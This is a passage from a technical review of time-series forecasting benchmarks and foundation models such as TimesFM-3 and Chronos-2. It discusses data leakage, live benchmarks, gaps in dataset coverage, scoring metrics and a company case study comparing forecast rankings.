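Researchers can also rule out leaked values by generating the test data themselves. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine processes, including seasonal patterns, sudden shifts in level, growth that levels off, and sales that occur only occasionally. They used four lengths, from 24 to 200 values, and generated 200 series for each of the 36 combinations of process and length. TimesFM-3 and five classical methods then forecast the next 12 steps of each series.

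TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean MASE in 16 scenarios and a classical method had it in 20. To see how badly each method could fail, the researchers divided its error in each scenario by the lowest error of any method there:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
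| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

ARIMA, an extension of autoregression, had its worst result on seasonal data with only 24 monthly values, or two yearly cycles. The software was given the 12-month season length but selected a non-seasonal model for every series, because two cycles were too few to estimate a seasonal one. With at least four cycles, ARIMA's error on the same process was 21–24% below TimesFM-3's.

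The worst ratio also depends on which methods are in the comparison. In a later version of the experiment, the classical methods had to test for a season instead of being told its length. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55, although ARIMA's forecasts in the two-cycle scenario were no better. The ratio fell because ARIMA had been measured there against the seasonal naive forecast, which did far worse without the season's length.

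Other foundation models were less consistent than TimesFM-3, with worst ratios ranging from 2.18 for TimesFM 2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-3's advantage also disappeared at longer horizons. Over steps 25 to 48, its worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA, even with the process that levels off excluded. On that process, TimesFM-3's mean forecast given 200 past values fell to 128, while the series stayed near 200.

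Simulation prevents leakage, and researchers also know which process produced each series. They can therefore see whether a method fails because it assumes the wrong kind of process or because it has too little data to estimate the right one. But a model may still have seen similar processes in training. Google trained TimesFM-3 partly on synthetic series, which may have come from similar formulas.

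Simulated results also may not carry over to real series. Ebrahim and colleagues matched each of 1,000 monthly series from M4 to its ten nearest simulated series, using measures such as trend and seasonality. They then used the simulated results to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA on the real series. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results. The simulation is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but not for choosing a method for a particular series.

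The researchers had fixed their main tests and five hypotheses in advance, and none of the hypotheses held without qualification. They decided afterwards to use the worst ratio as a summary.

### Later macroeconomic data

The same team also tested the methods on 101 monthly economic series from FRED-MD, a public database. Each method received 20 years of data up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18 months. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, 0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The difference wasn't significant, and TimesFM-3 significantly beat only the seasonal naive forecast. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates too far.

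TimesFM-3 came out after this test period too, so the test again relies on Google's documentation. TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the period. When the researchers counted only the months from November 2025, ARIMA still led with 0.722, and TimesFM-3, at 0.857, did worse than every method except the naive forecasts.

All the data came from the database's August 2026 edition. Statistical offices often revise economic figures, so the histories may include corrections published after December 2024, which a forecast made at the time could not have used.

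### Preregistered tests on futures and carbon intensity

Researchers who test a model on data recorded after its training can still try many comparisons and report the most favourable. In a *preregistered* study, they specify their data, methods and criteria before they see the results. Two such studies from November 2026 had opposite results.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five foundation models on futures contracts whose prices follow the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 share indices. The 160 tests combined the five models with four ways of preparing the input, four horizons from 5 to 120 minutes, and the two markets. To succeed, a model needed a mean absolute error at least 0.5% below that of a no-change forecast, with the whole 95% confidence interval also below that forecast's error.

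None of the 160 tests succeeded on data from January 2025 to spring 2026. With ordinary prices as input, the models' errors were 2–15% higher than the no-change forecast's. Another 120 tests used 39 trading days from September and October 2026, after every model had been released, and none succeeded.

Two sets of forecasts that seemed successful did worse than simple baselines. The models' price forecasts had a correlation above 0.9996 with actual prices, but the no-change forecast had an even higher correlation, because prices move so little in an hour or two. Moirai 2 met the registered criterion for forecasting volatility five minutes ahead, beating a standard volatility model by 2–3%. However, the researcher had scaled its input by a moving average of recent volatility, and that average alone was more accurate than Moirai 2.

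To find out how small an effect the study could detect, Upadhyay planted patterns in artificial returns. If each one-minute movement had a 60% chance of repeating the direction of the last, even a forecaster that knew the rule would rarely have passed at this sample size. The results therefore don't show that returns are unpredictable. The preregistration was weak, because it consisted of time-stamped files on his own computer and he didn't keep earlier versions of the plan. This matters less than usual, because a researcher who adjusted the plan to get a striking result would be unlikely to end up with 0 out of 160.

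The foundation models did much better in Nicolaysen (2026), *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*. The study forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) for the next 96 hours in nine zones of Norway and Sweden. It compared Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, a model from Mistral AI, with a seasonal ARIMA model and a set of decision trees. On 361 daily forecasts from 2025, the foundation models had mean percentage errors of 6.2–6.4%, compared with 7.6% for ARIMA and 7.3% for the trees. All three foundation models beat ARIMA in every zone.

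Part of that lead could come from unequal inputs. The foundation models received the latest 8,192 hours of data, almost a year. For the 2025 test, Nicolaysen fitted both baselines to data that ended in December 2023, and ARIMA received only the latest 45 days at each forecast.

Leakage could also have affected the 2025 results, because Timestral came out on 15 October 2026 and Mistral AI hasn't disclosed its training data. Nicolaysen therefore added a second test on 14 forecasts that started after the release. The foundation models' errors were again lower, by 0.7–1.3 percentage points, but he reported all six comparisons as "not determined". Before running the models, he had calculated the *minimum detectable effect*, the same measure that Sikder and Pillutla call a leaderboard's resolution:

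$$\text{MDE}=\frac{t_{0.975}+t_{0.80}}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference in error between two methods, with an allowance for overlapping forecasts, and $c$ is a correction for small samples. The two $t$ values come from Student's $t$ distribution. With $n=14$ and $\sigma^2=7.65$, the result is

$$\frac{2.160+0.870}{0.749}\sqrt{\frac{7.65}{14}}\approx 2.99.$$

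Every difference was below 2.99 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 1.3 points would take about 44 daily forecasts, and detecting one of 0.73 points would take about 120.

The rule may have been too strict, because Nicolaysen estimated $\sigma^2$ from the difference between the two baselines, and the comparisons with foundation models may be less noisy. Four of those six comparisons had p-values below 0.05. But 14 four-day forecasts that start on consecutive days cover only 17 days, or about four separate periods, so those p-values are fragile too. The foundation models' lead wasn't significantly larger on the 2025 data than on the later data, though this test could have missed moderate leakage.

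Together, the two studies suggest that a foundation model's usefulness depends heavily on whether the series contains a pattern it can learn. Carbon intensity follows daily and weekly cycles in demand and generation, but traders quickly remove any obvious pattern from futures prices.

### Electricity prices, old and new

In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) tested four foundation models on data from a 2014 competition and on new data from 2025. Toto did best of the four on the competition data and would have placed eighth in the competition.

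On the 2025 data, Chronos-2 did best when it also received inputs such as electricity demand and fuel prices. Its mean absolute error was then 4.11, against 4.20 for the best specialised method, and averaging the two forecasts lowered the error to 3.92. With past prices alone, Chronos-2's error was 4.70, and automatic ARIMA, at 4.64, beat all four foundation models. Chronos-2 still did better than ARIMA in that setting on the measure that scores a range of possible outcomes.

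Toto fell behind Chronos-2 on the newer data, as expected if leakage had helped Toto on the old competition data. But market conditions also differ between the two datasets, so the change in rank is weak evidence of leakage. Chronos-2 was released after most of 2025 had passed, so the researchers rely on its disclosed training data to rule out leakage.

### Live benchmarks

Meyer and colleagues concluded from their study of leakage that benchmarks need a different design, the *live benchmark*. Its organisers collect models' forecasts before the outcomes exist, and they repeat this indefinitely.

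*TS-Arena* (2025) tests models on 186 energy series, using values that haven't been recorded when the forecasts are submitted. In one of its daily rounds, the platform publishes the latest 1,000 quarter-hourly values of electricity demand at 8:00. Entrants must submit their forecasts for the next day by 8:14, before the next value arrives. The platform calculates each model's MASE once all the outcomes are known. It also stores the data as they stood at the time of the forecast, so later corrections can't affect a rerun.

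The results in the April 2026 version are less strict than this procedure. To fill the leaderboard, the organisers ran the models retrospectively on 2025, letting each enter only from its release date. This produced more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million test values. Models received Elo ratings, as chess players do, based on which had the lower error when both took part in a round:

| Model | Rounds | Elo rating | Mean MASE |
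|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1,289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1,270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2, small | 1,150 | 1,263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1,902 | 1,240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 5,090 | 1,214 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

The mean errors aren't directly comparable because Chronos-2 entered only in October, so its average covers the autumn and early winter, while Chronos-Bolt's covers the whole year. Elo ratings avoid this problem by comparing models only within shared rounds. The top models' confidence intervals overlap widely, but they come from replaying the same rounds in random order. They therefore measure how much the order affects the ratings, and are little guide to how the ratings would change with other series or another year.

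Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, cover more fields, with 17 datasets that include river flow, shared bicycles, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. Models are scored only on outcomes that appear after they join. The main results, for June 2026, use ten of the datasets. Besides the root mean squared error (RMSE), the researchers used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares a forecast's whole range of probabilities with the outcome. These are the mean ranks among 12 methods:

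| Model | Rank by RMSE | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto | 10.70 | 2.95 |

Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 lead the static benchmarks, but on the live data they ranked below most other foundation models by CRPS. Wen and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks don't measure how well models cope with changing conditions. The RMSE ranks don't support this, since the same three models lead the live data by that metric.

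The scoring method may have caused the reversal. If a model supplies only one value for each step, the platform treats that value as certain, and the CRPS equals the absolute error. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecast of the correct distribution has an expected CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or $0.56\sigma$. A forecast of only the distribution's centre has an expected CRPS of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or $0.80\sigma$, which is 41% worse although the central forecast is identical. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 can produce full distributions, but if the platform used only their central values, their scores would worsen in this way.

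Other evidence supports this. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that rankings by a similar probabilistic score largely agreed with rankings by MASE on their data from 2026. In Wen and colleagues' own weekly CRPS rankings for July, the lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS. A difference in scoring seems more likely than a real change in conditions to have lifted three of these models from the lower half within weeks.

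### The cost of waiting

Shchur and colleagues, who created fev-bench, object that live benchmarks are poorly suited to developing models because researchers may have to wait months for the outcomes. The wait depends on how far ahead the models forecast. *TS-Arena* can score a day-ahead forecast the next day, while the 18-month forecasts of economic series would have taken a year and a half to score. Even with short horizons, researchers need many rounds to separate similar models. By Nicolaysen's formula, detecting differences of the size he saw would take between six weeks and four months of daily forecasts. A developer comparing 40 settings can't wait that long for each decision.

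Developers can use static data for those decisions and a live benchmark to check the finished model. Shchur and colleagues also see the two as complementary. *TS-Arena* also releases its past rounds every quarter for quick offline tests. Those archives are useful for testing models that already exist, but researchers can train later models on them and tune to them like any other test set.

Live benchmarks are also harder to run and narrower than static ones. Seven of the 17 datasets in *LiveHouse-TS* had gaps during collection, so the main results omit them. *TS-Arena* covers only energy and can't yet supply inputs such as weather forecasts, so it leaves out coal and gas generation, which depend on such inputs. *Impermanent* (2026), another live benchmark, so far uses only GitHub activity.

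Live benchmarks all need data that someone publishes openly and promptly. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that developers are especially likely to have collected earlier data from these same sources for training. A live benchmark can therefore keep its test values new indefinitely but still test models mostly on familiar kinds of data.

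## Which forecasting problems the datasets leave out

New test values prevent leakage, but they don't show how a model handles kinds of series missing from the benchmark. The series in a collection can come from different fields, such as electricity, traffic and weather, or they can differ in statistical behaviour, with some following regular cycles, some jumping suddenly and some being mostly zeros. Variety of behaviour matters more for comparing models, because most models receive only the numbers. Much the same method may suit hourly car counts and hourly electricity demand, while sales of two products in one shop may need different methods.

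### Strong, regular cycles

Saqur and colleagues argue that the standard datasets cover several subjects but a narrow range of behaviour. They describe a series as the sum of a repeating part and a trend:

$$x(t)=P(t)+T(t), \qquad P(t+w)=P(t),$$

where $w$ is the length of the cycle. If a forecaster copies the value from one cycle earlier, the repeating part cancels and the error is

$$x(t+w)-x(t)=T(t+w)-T(t).$$

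The forecast is wrong only by the amount that the trend moved during one cycle.

Suppose a sensor takes four readings a day: 10, 30, 50 and 30 on Monday; 11, 31, 51 and 31 on Tuesday; and 12, 32, 52 and 32 on Wednesday. A forecast for Wednesday that copies Tuesday's values is off by 1 each time. The naive forecast, which repeats Tuesday's last reading of 31, is off by 10.5 on average. A neural network with an average error of 0.9 would look far better than the naive forecast but only slightly better than copying Tuesday's values.

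SparseTSF, a network with fewer than 1,000 parameters, separates out the repeating part of a series and forecasts ETT almost as accurately as much larger models. Strong cycles in the data would also explain why linear models and autoregression do well on ETT.

As evidence, Saqur and colleagues plotted how strongly each ETT channel correlates with its own past, before and after the start of the test period. They report daily cycles that persist across the split. The labels on their plots support this less clearly, since they mark 24 hours as the main period both before and after the split for only four of the 14 hourly channels. Some of the other labels, such as 9 and 15 hours, match no obvious rhythm, so the software may have picked the wrong peaks.

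The datasets aren't entirely regular either. Exchange has hardly any repeating pattern, and Qiu and colleagues show a series in Electricity that changes abruptly.

Periodic data can still separate good models from bad ones. *It's TIME* splits its channels at the median seasonal strength. On the weakly seasonal half, most of its 12 foundation models have about 0.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. The models differ much more on the strongly seasonal half. Qiu and colleagues found that Transformers beat linear models on data with marked seasonality, while linear models did well on data with rising trends or large shifts. The main problem with the standard datasets is therefore that they test little besides how well models forecast cycles.

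### Breaks, changing volatility and intermittent demand

Saqur and colleagues list seven ways in which a series can change over time, with a classical method for each:

| Behaviour | Example | Classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Global temperature | ARIMA on the changes between values |
| Seasonal pattern | Quarterly sales | Seasonal ARIMA |
| Structural break, a sudden lasting change | Economic shock, new policy | Models that switch between regimes |
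| Changing volatility | Financial returns | GARCH, which forecasts the size of movements |
| Change in the whole distribution | User behaviour | Quantile regression |
| Concept drift, a change in how variables are related | Choices on a streaming service | Models updated continually |
| Statistics that vary in a cycle | Brain activity, vibration | Wavelets |

After a structural break, a forecast that copies the previous day's values is wrong only briefly. If a sensor's readings dropped by 8 on Thursday and stayed lower, copying Wednesday's values would miss by about 8 all day, but Friday's forecast would copy the new level from Thursday. A model fitted to years of earlier data might keep forecasting too high for much longer. To compare how models handle breaks, a benchmark needs many of them, because each break gives only one independent case.

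Forecasts of changing volatility need a different kind of score. A share's average daily return may be close to zero in both calm and turbulent weeks, so the best single-value forecast hardly changes. MSE and MAE score only that value, so they don't reward a model for predicting that the likely range of returns has doubled. Scores such as the CRPS do, because they compare the whole predicted distribution with the actual return.

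*Intermittent demand* means sales that occur only now and then, as with spare parts. It can make a useless forecast look best. Suppose a shop sells 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 and 0 units of a part over ten days. A forecast of zero has an MAE of 0.8, while a forecast of the true average, 0.8 units a day, has an MAE of 1.28. A shop that chose its model by MAE would stock none of the part. The average forecast has the lower MSE, 2.76 against 3.40 for the zero forecast.

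In newer collections, quality checks can remove series that are mostly zeros, such as the daily sales of a product that doesn't sell on most days. *It's TIME* flags a channel if its five most frequent values make up most of the data, and human reviewers then decide whether to keep the channel.

A second rule replaces any value more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median, which removes faulty sensor readings. But if more than three-quarters of the values in a window of sales data are zero, the interquartile range is zero, so the rule as published would replace every sale in that window as an error.

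The benchmark also removes channels that a statistical test can't distinguish from random noise. These channels would be of little use for identifying the best model, but removing them makes forecasting look easier than it is for users who have such series.

### Channels that add little to one another

The standard datasets also rarely test whether a model can use one channel to forecast another. Abdelmalak and colleagues compared two versions of four models: channel-independent versions, which ignore other channels, and channel-dependent versions, which use them. On the seven standard datasets, the channel-independent versions won 21 of 28 comparisons. In three of the comparisons, all on Traffic, one version ran out of memory and counted as the loser, but the channel-independent versions won at least 20 of the other 25. On the six simulated systems, the channel-dependent versions won 18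 of 24.

To measure the dependence directly, the researchers used a *Granger causality* test, which asks whether the past of channel B improves a linear forecast of channel A that already uses A's own past. If $S_1$ is the sum of squared errors without B and $S_2$ the sum with it, the test statistic is

$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/k}{S_2/(N-p)},$$

where $k$ is the number of coefficients added for B, $p$ the total number of coefficients and $N$ the number of observations. If B adds nothing, $F$ is about 1. These are the averages over the datasets, with the share of channel pairs significant at the 5% level:

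| Past steps used | Standard datasets, mean F | Significant pairs | Simulated systems, mean F | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.46 | 61% | 335.21 | 73% |
| 96 | 1.40 | 45% | 88.50 | 68% |
| 192 | 1.23 | 27% | 35.29 | 63% |

On the standard datasets the dependence is weak, though more pairs are significant than the 5% or so expected by chance. It also shrinks as the history grows. In the same test on 40 datasets from the Monash archive, the mean $F$ for hourly electricity falls from 32.55 with 7 past steps to 1.21 with 192. Seven hours of one client's consumption don't include the same hour yesterday, so another client's data can help to show what time of day the forecast starts. With eight days of history, the client's own past already contains the daily and weekly cycles. Two channels can therefore be highly correlated without either helping to forecast the other.

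The test is a rough guide. It used only the first 1,000 steps of each dataset, which is about ten days for the 15-minute ETT sets. Two of the six simulated systems, both based on the Lorenz equations, produce nearly all of the 335.21. Another simulated system, Hopfield, has a mean $F$ of 2.86 with 30 past steps, below Electricity's 4.34 and Traffic's 4.71. But all four models did better on Hopfield when they combined channels, while at least three of the four did worse on Electricity. A linear test can miss nonlinear dependence, which may explain the mismatch. The mismatch weakens the researchers' advice to run this test before choosing between the two kinds of model.

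The standard datasets contain little useful information across channels, so a poor score on them doesn't show that a model such as iTransformer or Crossformer combines channels badly. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that using other channels helps mainly on datasets whose channels are strongly correlated.

### Information and difficulties missing from the tasks

In practice, forecasters often have more data than the past values of the series. A shop that plans a half-price promotion for Friday knows the date, which no model can infer from past sales alone. Such inputs are called *covariates*. Some, like promotions and holidays, are known in advance. Others, like footfall, are known only up to the present, and some, like a shop's location, never change.

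Shchur and colleagues measured how much covariates help on the 42 fev-bench tasks where they change over time. Covariates lowered the error of Chronos-2 by about 10% and that of TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model, by 13%. On 35 tasks with several target channels, forecasting the channels together instead of separately lowered the errors of Chronos-2 and Toto by only about 1%. Benchmarks have nevertheless focused far more on multiple channels than on covariates. *It's TIME* even turns some covariates into targets. For example, a study of wind in northeast China used temperature as a supporting input, but models tested on the benchmark must forecast it.

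Most benchmarks also require measurements at equal intervals. A hospital may record a patient's heart rate every minute but run blood tests only twice a day. Putting both on an hourly grid averages every 60 heart-rate readings into one and fills most of the blood-test column with values that were never measured. *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data* (ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues, presented at the ICML conference in 2026) reports that such preprocessing greatly reduces accuracy and affects some architectures more than others. Conventional benchmarks can't measure these effects because every model receives data already on the grid. The paper proposes a benchmark of data from nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate that keeps the original time stamps.

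The datasets also leave out series with short histories. *It's TIME* discards series that are short for their sampling interval, and fev-bench requires at least $2H+1$ past values before the first forecast, where $H$ is the horizon. A 30-day forecast of daily sales therefore needs at least 61 days of past sales. A product launched last week can't meet this requirement, and one that goes on sale tomorrow has no history at all. Forecasters call this a *cold start* and usually handle it by using similar products and fixed facts such as category and price.

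Confidential commercial series remain the hardest to include. Companies have released some through Kaggle competitions, including sales from Rossmann drugstores and Walmart, and fev-bench contains 20 retail datasets. But companies choose what to release, so even a large collection of public sales data may not resemble the private series that other companies forecast.

### Four newer collections compared

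The newer collections fill some of these gaps:

| | TFB | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | It's TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 116 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Domains | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Tasks with covariates | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Data sources | Earlier public datasets | Earlier public datasets | Earlier collections, Kaggle, specialist archives | Government sites, industry and academic partners, open archives, competitions |
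| Forecasts scored | Single values | Single values and ranges | Single values and ranges | Single values and ranges |
| Summary | Errors for each dataset | Mean rank, and errors relative to seasonal naive | Win rate and skill score | Geometric mean of errors relative to seasonal naive |

These counts depend on definitions. Shchur and colleagues give the figure of 116 for TFB, which Qiu and colleagues describe as 25 multivariate datasets and 8,068 single series. Shchur and colleagues count 50 tasks in *It's TIME*, apparently ignoring its multiple horizons. They also count 55 datasets in GIFT-Eval, probably because they treat each sampling interval as a separate dataset, while Aksu and colleagues count 23.

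A collection can also cover its listed domains unevenly. Economics and finance supply 69% of GIFT-Eval's series but only 16% of its values, because those series are short. Healthcare supplies less than 0.1% of the values.

In *It's TIME*, 39 of the 98 tasks are to forecast measurements of Australian coastal waters, such as currents, temperature and salinity, at several sampling intervals and three horizons each. Only four tasks involve sales. The main score counts every task equally, so the coastal tasks together carry about ten times the weight of the sales tasks.

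### Win rate and skill score

Shchur and colleagues summarise fev-bench results in two ways. The *win rate* is the probability that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half a win. For $R$ tasks and $M$ models, where $E_{rj}$ is the error of model $j$ on task $r$,

$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbf{1}[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right).$$

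The *skill score* is the average reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, whose error on task $r$ is $E_{r\beta}$:

$$S_j=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R}.$$

Each ratio is limited to between 0.01 and 100, so one failed forecast can't dominate the result.

Win rate and skill score can rank models differently. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast has an error of 1 on each of three tasks. Model A has an error of 0.90 on all three, and model B has errors of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. A wins five of its six comparisons with B and the naive forecast, a win rate of 83%, while B wins four of its six, or 67%. But B's skill score is 29% and A's is 10%, because B's large improvement on the third task counts for more in the skill score.

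In fev-bench's results for MASE, the leading model is clear and the order below it is not:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| Toto | 66.6% | 28.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| CatBoost, decision trees | 52.4% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 47.7% | 16.4% |
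| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0% |

TabPFN-TS is sixth by win rate but fourth by skill score, so it probably wins by larger margins than the models ranked near it. Win rates give the same order as mean ranks, so, unlike skill scores, they also depend on which other models are included.

To see which differences between models are reliable, Shchur and colleagues recalculated the scores 1,000 times, each time on 100 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed. On the score for ranges of outcomes, Chronos-2 reliably led each of the other models, while TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 were too close to separate. This procedure estimates how much the results depend on the mix of tasks, but not how the models would perform on cold starts or irregular data, because the benchmark contains neither.

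### Whose problem an average describes

A broader collection gives a better estimate of average performance, but few users need to forecast the sea, cloud servers and vehicle sales together. Saqur and colleagues show how an average favours generalists by inventing a contest for best athlete, covering running, cricket, football and chess. One of the researchers, who is good at all four, gets a higher weighted average than Usain Bolt or Magnus Carlsen. The scores are only illustrative, because chatbots estimated how the champions would do outside their own sports.

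They also compare foundation models to a statistical result called *Stein's paradox*. When someone estimates three or more quantities, pulling all the estimates towards a common value can reduce the total error while making the estimate of an unusual quantity much worse. Suppose nine products sell 10 units a day on average and a tenth sells 30, and each is estimated separately with an error variance of 16. The expected squared errors add up to 160. Moving every estimate halfway towards 12, the overall average, lowers the expected squared error to 5 for each of the nine ordinary products but raises it to 85 for the tenth. The total falls to 130.

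Saqur and colleagues don't test whether foundation models treat an unusual series as an ordinary one. A foundation model may not do so, because it takes each series' recent past as input and can adapt its forecasts to it.

The evidence on how much the best model varies between fields is mixed. Aksu and colleagues (2024) found that the large Moirai model had the best mean rank on economics and finance data, at 3.17 against 6.67 for PatchTST. On web and cloud data, PatchTST had the best mean rank, at 3.95 against 8.35 for Moirai. Part of PatchTST's advantage there could come from having been trained on each dataset.

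Differences among newer foundation models seem smaller. The ranking on fev-bench hardly changed when Shchur and colleagues gave every domain equal weight, or when they did the same for every sampling frequency. In *It's TIME*, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 take the top two places for most kinds of series behaviour, but Toto ranks third on series whose statistical properties drift over time and sixth on stable ones.

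According to *It's TIME*, rankings also change when every channel counts equally instead of every task. The uneven spread of channels across tasks may explain this. In the paper's list of datasets, records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service make up only three of the 98 tasks but about 70% of the channels, while sea data makes up 40% of the tasks and about 9% of the channels. Neither weighting is likely to match a particular user's needs.

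### Benchmarks for one type of series

Saqur and colleagues therefore want separate benchmarks for different types of task, like those language researchers use for translation and question answering. *TempusBench*, a forecasting benchmark presented at a 2025 workshop, has a similar aim. It criticises earlier benchmarks for defining tasks by horizon or domain while overlooking properties such as seasonality.

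A specialised benchmark can use a baseline and score suited to its problem. A volatility benchmark could use GARCH as a baseline and score the forecast range of outcomes, and one for spare parts could measure the cost of holding too much or too little stock. Specialised benchmarks could also require comparison with the best methods in the field, which general papers on weather forecasting often leave out.

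A series can belong to several types at once. *It's TIME* describes each channel by seven yes-or-no features, which gives 128 possible combinations. Its roughly 6,600 channels average about 52 per combination, and most would come from Azure. Users also can't know in advance what type the period they need to forecast will be, because a series that has been regular for years may have a structural break next month.

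Matching series by their features may not identify the best method either. Ebrahim and colleagues found this when they matched real series to simulated ones, though matching them to other real series might work better. Having many small benchmarks would also make it easier for researchers to pick one that favours their model.

A broad benchmark that publishes results for every task is a compromise, because users can choose the tasks closest to their own or weight them differently. A retailer could look only at the retail tasks in fev-bench. But with about 20 tasks instead of 100, the margin of error would be roughly $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as wide. The retailer also still wouldn't learn how well the models forecast sales of products with no sales history.

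## Whether better scores bring better results in practice

A benchmark table can show that a model had the lowest error on the benchmark's own series. Readers often infer that the model will also have the lowest error on their own data, and that its forecasts will help them make better decisions. A company can check the model's accuracy by running it on past records. To check the decisions, it also has to know how it will use the forecasts and what each kind of mistake costs.

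### One company, two rankings

Even a company that tests models on its own data can reach opposite conclusions. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, give an example from their employer, Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. Using records from January 2021 to July 2026, they forecast how much work customers would buy in each of the next six months. The company's deployed method takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth. They compared it with other methods in two tests:

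| | Market total | Individual buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Start dates for forecasts | 22 | 8 |
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Error measure | WAPE | RMSSE |
| Rank of the deployed method | 2 | 23 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |

WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. RMSSE is like MASE but uses squared errors.

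Because the two tests differ in several ways, Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and eight start dates. The deployed method again came second on the market total, but it came 17th on individual buyers. The difference in error measures doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers write that the method rises to first when the total is also scored with RMSSE, although one of their tables puts it fifth by that measure.

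Adding the buyers together reverses the ranking. Suppose one customer spent $10,000 last March and $30,000 this March, while another did the opposite. Copying last year's values misses each customer by $20,000 but gets the total exactly right. At Field Nation, the market total moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, while the median buyer moves by 32%. When the researchers split the buyers into five groups by size and forecast each group's total, the deployed method's place by mean rank fell from fifth to 12th. With 625 groups of about nine buyers each, it fell to 17th.

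The significance test on the market total also uses only 126 monthly errors, compared with 66,068 errors for the test on individual buyers, so it could easily miss a real difference. Still, all 19 methods that beat the deployed one on individual buyers remained significantly better when the researchers averaged the errors within each month, which left only 25 values.

The two rankings are useful for different purposes. A finance department that plans total revenue has little reason to replace the deployed method, but a manager who plans for individual customers has a strong reason to do so.

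Deep models did well on individual buyers, but so did simple methods:

| Rank | Method | Mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the buyers | 0.806 |
| 3 | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 |
| 4 | Moirai 2 | 0.833 |
| 7 | Weighted average of recent months | 0.850 |
| 8 | Chronos-2 | 0.852 |
| 23 | Deployed method | 1.090 |

DeepAR's error was 26% below the deployed method's, and the weighted average's was 22% below. DeepAR's lead over the weighted average is uncertain because it couldn't forecast buyers with short histories, so its average error omits about a tenth of the cases. IMAPA, a classical method for intermittent demand, had the best mean rank on the cases that every method could forecast.

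Chronos-2 clearly led fev-bench, but on the company's data it ranked behind three other foundation models and a weighted average. Direct leakage can't explain this result, because the data are private. A benchmark's leader may therefore be a sensible model to try first, but users still need to test it against alternatives.

Islam and Mohammed found the same reversal on Walmart's M5 sales data, where a method like the deployed one ranked first of seven at forecasting total sales but last at forecasting sales of individual products in individual stores. The reversal was weaker on Australian tourism data, whose separate series are already smooth. Only one of the other six methods was significantly better there.

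They also tested a rule the company uses to choose methods, which averages the forecasts of the three methods that did best on each buyer's earlier data. This closed 55% of the gap between always using the deployed method and picking the best method with hindsight. Using DeepAR wherever possible closed 52%, so choosing separately for each buyer added little. All these gains are in forecast error, and the study doesn't measure whether the company made better decisions.

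### When the more accurate forecast costs more

A shop that orders stock every morning has to weigh unsold goods against missed sales. If $Q$ is the order, $D$ the demand, $h$ the cost of each unsold unit and $b$ the cost of each missed sale, the day's cost is

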